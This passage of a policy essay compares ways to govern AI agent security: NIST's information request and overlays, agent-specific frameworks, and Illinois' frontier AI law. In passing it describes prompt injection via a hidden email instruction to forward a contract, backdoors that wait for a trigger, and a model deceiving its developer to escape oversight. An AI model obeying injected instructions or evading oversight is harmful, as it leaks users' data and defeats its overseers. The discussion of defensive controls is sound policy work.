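NIST asked only about agents that make lasting changes outside their own software, and mainly about risks from the models inside them. It listed three kinds of risk: attacks through hostile data (such as poisoning and prompt injection), deliberately placed backdoors, and harmful behaviour by uncompromised models. Ordinary software attacks, such as the one on LiteLLM, were mostly outside the request.

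The questions covered threats, defences, how to assess an agent, how to limit and monitor its surroundings, and what government and researchers should do next. In a question that bears directly on the nurse's case, NIST asked what documentation model developers could give to the companies that build agents on their models, and which disclosures might create new weaknesses if made mandatory or public.

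NIST published its summary of the replies, AI 800-5, in May. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents pose new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information, and promote standards.

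This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because NIST's questions encouraged it. NIST asked which threats were unique to agents, so a respondent who thought there were none would have had to reject the question. NIST had also announced that the replies would inform voluntary guidelines, which gave respondents little reason to propose laws. Many respondents also sell agents or products that secure agents.

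Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, find in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that the most common position in the filings was to extend the existing frameworks. They attribute it to "almost everyone" and name Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, CSET and two trade associations, but don't give a count. Several filers also wanted at least one control outside the model, enforced by ordinary code. Some cited research in which attackers who adapted to a defence beat it more than 90% of the time.

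### Adding to what exists

The case for extension is that many organisations already have staff, software and auditors set up to work with NIST's documents, and a parallel framework would make them repeat much of that work. NIST's plan for overlays relies on this reasoning. Its concept paper, as quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), describes the controls in SP 800-53 as a "technical foundation" that organisations can adapt to threats specific to AI.

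Supporters of extending the existing frameworks don't necessarily think they are adequate. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, identifies significant gaps in guidance on giving agents access to tools and on how several agents should interact securely in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. NIST could address that with a new definition, and its October practices on control incidents were a step towards one.

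#### Rewriting one control

NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with additions and guidance, tailored to a particular kind of system. The least-privilege control in SP 800-53, AC-6, shows what the tailoring involves. It allows users, and processes acting for them, only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". Whether Anna's mail agent complied depends on how its task is defined. If the task is "handle Anna's mail", then sending messages is necessary, and the agent complied with AC-6 when it forwarded her contract.

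An overlay could remove this ambiguity. NIST hasn't published one for agents, so the last column here is an illustration.

| Part of AC-6 | What it asks for now | What an overlay for a mail agent could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Only the access that assigned tasks need | The same, where "task" means the user's present request and not the agent's general job |
| Review of privileges | Review them at an interval the organisation chooses, and remove those nobody needs | Remove every permission when the request is complete, or after 15 minutes |
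| Logging | Record the use of privileged functions | Have the mail server record each message sent, in a log the agent can't change |
| Guidance | General advice about users, processes and accounts | If an agent reads mail from strangers, have the mail server block messages to new addresses unless a person approves them |

The overlay also gives an assessor a control to test. She could hide a request to forward a contract in one email, ask the agent to list the morning's messages, and then run a script that tries to send the contract with the agent's permissions. If the mail server blocks the attempt, the control works, whether or not the model would have followed the hidden request.

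Some of the necessary wording already exists. The October incident practices, as The Vanguard USA summarises them, recommend single-use infrastructure, a monitored gateway for network traffic, and "canaries". A canary is a decoy, such as a fake password, that an agent has no reason to touch. If the invoice agent had found a fake password in the manager's old mail and tried it, the company would have had an immediate warning.

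Tailoring becomes harder when the agent has to change its plan. In its February concept paper on identity, NIST asked whether permissions should adapt in real time, according to Biometric Update. Permissions that adapt to whatever the agent requests would let a hijacked agent gain more access. If permissions stay fixed, Anna will have to approve many exceptions, and she may start approving them without thinking. An overlay that left this choice to each organisation would bring back some of the vagueness it was meant to remove.

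#### How far NIST has got

NIST released its concept paper for overlays on 14 August 2025 under the name COSAiS, and renamed the project COSIS on 20 October 2026 to follow the executive order on "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. When NIST renamed the project, the project page had an annotated outline only for predictive systems, released in January. It had no draft text for the agent overlays, the most popular remedy for agents.

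NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is broader. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols for communication between agents, and research on agent security and identity. The project behind NIST's ten identity tenets is part of the initiative. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a legal commentary, claims that the launch on 17 February made agent risk a compliance obligation. That claim is premature, since the same commentary expects NIST to coordinate voluntary guidelines rather than issue mandates.

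### Frameworks written for agents

An extended framework keeps the assumptions of the original. The AI RMF, for example, is mostly written as if one organisation were managing one system. Someone writing a new framework can organise it around how much an agent may do and who is responsible for it.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI takes this approach. It calls for organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and access before they deploy it, and to divide responsibility among developers, deployers, suppliers and users. It also covers testing, gradual release, monitoring, what users need to know, and when a person must approve an action. The framework is voluntary and builds on a general AI framework Singapore first issued in 2019.

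The University of California, Berkeley, has published a risk-management profile for agents that follows the AI RMF's four functions. The profile is specific to agents but extends an older framework, so extending a framework and writing a new one can overlap.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* also claims only to complement the older texts, but it adds four stages of autonomy. In the first, the agent only makes recommendations. In the second, it shares the work with people. In the third, it carries out limited tasks under review, and in the fourth, it works more independently within rules that software enforces. At every stage, the system records the agent's goals, permissions, tool calls and approvals. An organisation could build this record far more easily than it could act on an instruction to make the agent accountable.

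The Three-Pillar framework would reduce human oversight as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes, because six months of correct work is evidence that the agent will keep getting ordinary work right, but it is poor evidence about attacks. A backdoor may not meet its trigger in those six months, and postmark-mcp was harmless until one update. In the framework's email agent example, a language model also decides whether the condition for asking a person has been met, so an attacker who can manipulate that model might be able to prevent the request. The example is only an illustration, and the paper reports no test of whether the framework prevents harm.

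In its reply to NIST, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, argues that a framework that certifies agents one at a time could approve every agent in a system whose combined behaviour is harmful. The experiments with naming games and pricing agents support this. However, the criticism applies to certifying single agents rather than to extending old frameworks, and NIST could address it in the overlay it plans for groups of agents, which would have to call for testing the agents together.

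### The case for binding duties

Voluntary guidance changes little if the companies that need it most ignore it. Illinois lawmakers acted on this view when they passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the state House, compared it to the safeguards governments built for cars, electricity and air travel (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

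Industry is divided. Anthropic supported the bill, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed it. Large developers may find such a law easy to accept because they already do part of what it requires and it also binds their rivals. Trade associations mostly asked NIST for voluntary guidance. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that "overly prescriptive or blanket" rules could hold back useful agents without improving safety much.

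This objection is persuasive against rules that name a technique. If a law had required every agent to use spotlighting, companies would have had to keep using it even after attackers learned to get around it. Wallsten and Oh Lam add that the firm whose design became the standard would gain a lasting advantage over its competitors. ACT, an association of app developers, told NIST not to assume that every company has the resources of a large cloud provider.

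The objection is weaker against rules about outcomes. A rule could require that an agent which reads strangers' mail be unable to send them private files, and let each company decide how to achieve this. But some outcomes need a numerical threshold, which is difficult to choose. Researchers at Princeton argued in their reply that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would fail once a day at the lower figure and once every 100 days at the higher one.

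Voluntary guidance is also not always as optional as its supporters expect. Wallsten and Oh Lam, like the lawyers at Arnold & Porter, expect voluntary standards to bind companies indirectly. Wallsten and Oh Lam add that federal purchasing rules could have this effect. If they are right, companies that ask for voluntary guidance could end up bound by it without the debate and amendments that a bill goes through.

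### A White House promise and an Illinois law

The White House Accord and the Illinois Act both call for outside auditors but differ greatly in legal force. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) sets out the Act's main duties, and Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, summarises the penalties. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes the 3 December meeting from which the Accord's dates come.

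| | White House Accord | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Six companies that signed | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; audits only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Outside audit | Companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Every year from 2028 |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Whether the company complies with its duties, including its safety framework |
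| Who receives the results | An independent committee of the company's board | The state's emergency agency and Attorney General; the public gets a redacted summary |
| Penalty for ignoring it | None in the text | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

The Accord's signatories should have an external auditor at least a year before Illinois requires one, and they have promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But the companies write those standards themselves, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or testing method. One company's auditor could try to break its controls while another's only read its documents, and both companies could claim to have kept the promise.

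The government has a separate voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models. Outsiders would need to read the scheme's text to look for gaps in it, but in August the White House wouldn't comment on whether it would publish the text, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

The Illinois Act binds companies even when compliance is inconvenient, but its fines are small. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $3 million fine is 0.006% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $1.5 billion. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, so victims can't sue under it. Publicity may matter more than the fines, because customers and investors could see a bad audit summary. From January 2027 the Act also bans material misstatements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a safety framework, according to National Law Review's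 *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). That gives companies a reason to write their frameworks carefully before the audits start.

Sources disagree on when the duty to report incidents begins. National Law Review gives January 2028, and Carahsoft gives January 2027. Once the duty applies, a developer must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape oversight "outside a controlled test", in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack on Hugging Face counts as outside a controlled test, since it began inside a test but reached a real company.

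The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is mainly about catastrophes. It defines catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people. A developer's framework must cover unauthorised changes to unreleased weights and the danger that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The second requirement is a real improvement, since OpenAI's thresholds didn't require enough protection during its own tests. But Hunton's list of required contents has no specific item on poisoned training data or prompt injection. Neither Anna's contract nor the nurse's passport would come near the threshold for catastrophe.

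### Which failings each remedy could repair

| Failing | Profiles and overlays | Frameworks for agents | Binding duties and audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Can repair it | Can repair it | Only for risks the law covers |
| Bare mention | Can repair it well | Can repair it if the controls are specific | Usually need a technical standard |
| Mismatched control | Only if someone tests the control | Only if someone tests the control | An audit can expose it by testing, but not by reading documents |
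| Misplaced duty | Mostly remains | Can describe a better division of duties | Can impose a better division |
| Unchecked duty | Remains, unless a contract or public buyer requires checks | Remains, with the same exceptions | Can repair it for the companies covered |

Overlays would help most with risks that frameworks only mention. They could also fill gaps with little work, because the replies to NIST already contain many of the missing entries. Anthropic, for example, listed poisoned memory and tampering with tools among the threats it studies. But an overlay for the agent builder can't make the model developer disclose anything, whereas a contract could if the developer is willing to sign one. Singapore's framework can recommend a fairer division of work, but the developer doesn't have to accept it.

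A law can place a duty on a company that has no contract with the victim. It can also place the duty on the wrong party, as Article 25 of the EU AI Act might do with the clinic that tells an office agent to rank applicants. The Illinois Act avoids part of this problem by regulating developers for things they control themselves, but it leaves out the agent builder, the tool supplier and the clinic.

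Audits and overlays are more useful together. TechNet, another trade association, complained that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reported. That criticism is fair when auditors have only general wording to apply, but much weaker when they can check whether a mail server rejects a forbidden message. An overlay supplies that kind of test, and a law can require someone to run it.

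None of these remedies would produce a reliable test for a backdoor or predict a model's next ability. An audit could still show whether a developer had looked for unexpected abilities, with what tools and for how long. An overlay could require limits that work even if the developer missed an ability.

The EU's attempt to combine a law with technical standards has been slow. The standards meant to add detail to the AI Act's high-risk duties were late, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone those duties. A US law that required companies to follow NIST's overlay for agents would face the same delay. Lawmakers could avoid some of that delay by putting the simplest outcome rules in the law itself, such as a requirement to keep an agent's logs where the agent can't alter them.
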